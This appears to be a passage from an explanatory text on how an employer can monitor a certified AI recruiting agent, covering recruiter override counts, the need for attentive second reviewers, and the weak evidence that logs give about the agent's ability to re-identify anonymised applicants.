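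Monitoring can reveal a large fall in capability fairly quickly. Suppose the recruiter handles 200 applications a month and normally overturns the agent's recommendation on about 15. The monthly count would usually vary between 8 and 22 by chance. If agreement fell to 80%, the recruiter would overturn about 40, and the problem would be obvious within a month. If agreement fell only to 89.2%, just below the certified minimum, the expected count would be about 22, which could also occur by chance in a single month with no fall in capability.

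The count is also reliable only if the recruiter pays attention. A recruiter who approves everything by reflex will overturn nothing, and the agent will appear to have improved. The employer can guard against this by asking a second recruiter to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's recommendations. This second review becomes essential if the employer removes the sign-off (C), because the first recruiter then no longer produces data that would show whether the agent is getting worse.

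Monitoring is much weaker evidence for the claim that the agent can't identify applicants. A single log in which the agent names someone from an anonymised record would show that it has the ability, and several would cast doubt on the 1% limit. But a year of logs in which it names no one would show very little, because recruiters have no reason to ask the agent who an applicant is, whereas a certifier's tester would try hard to make it answer.
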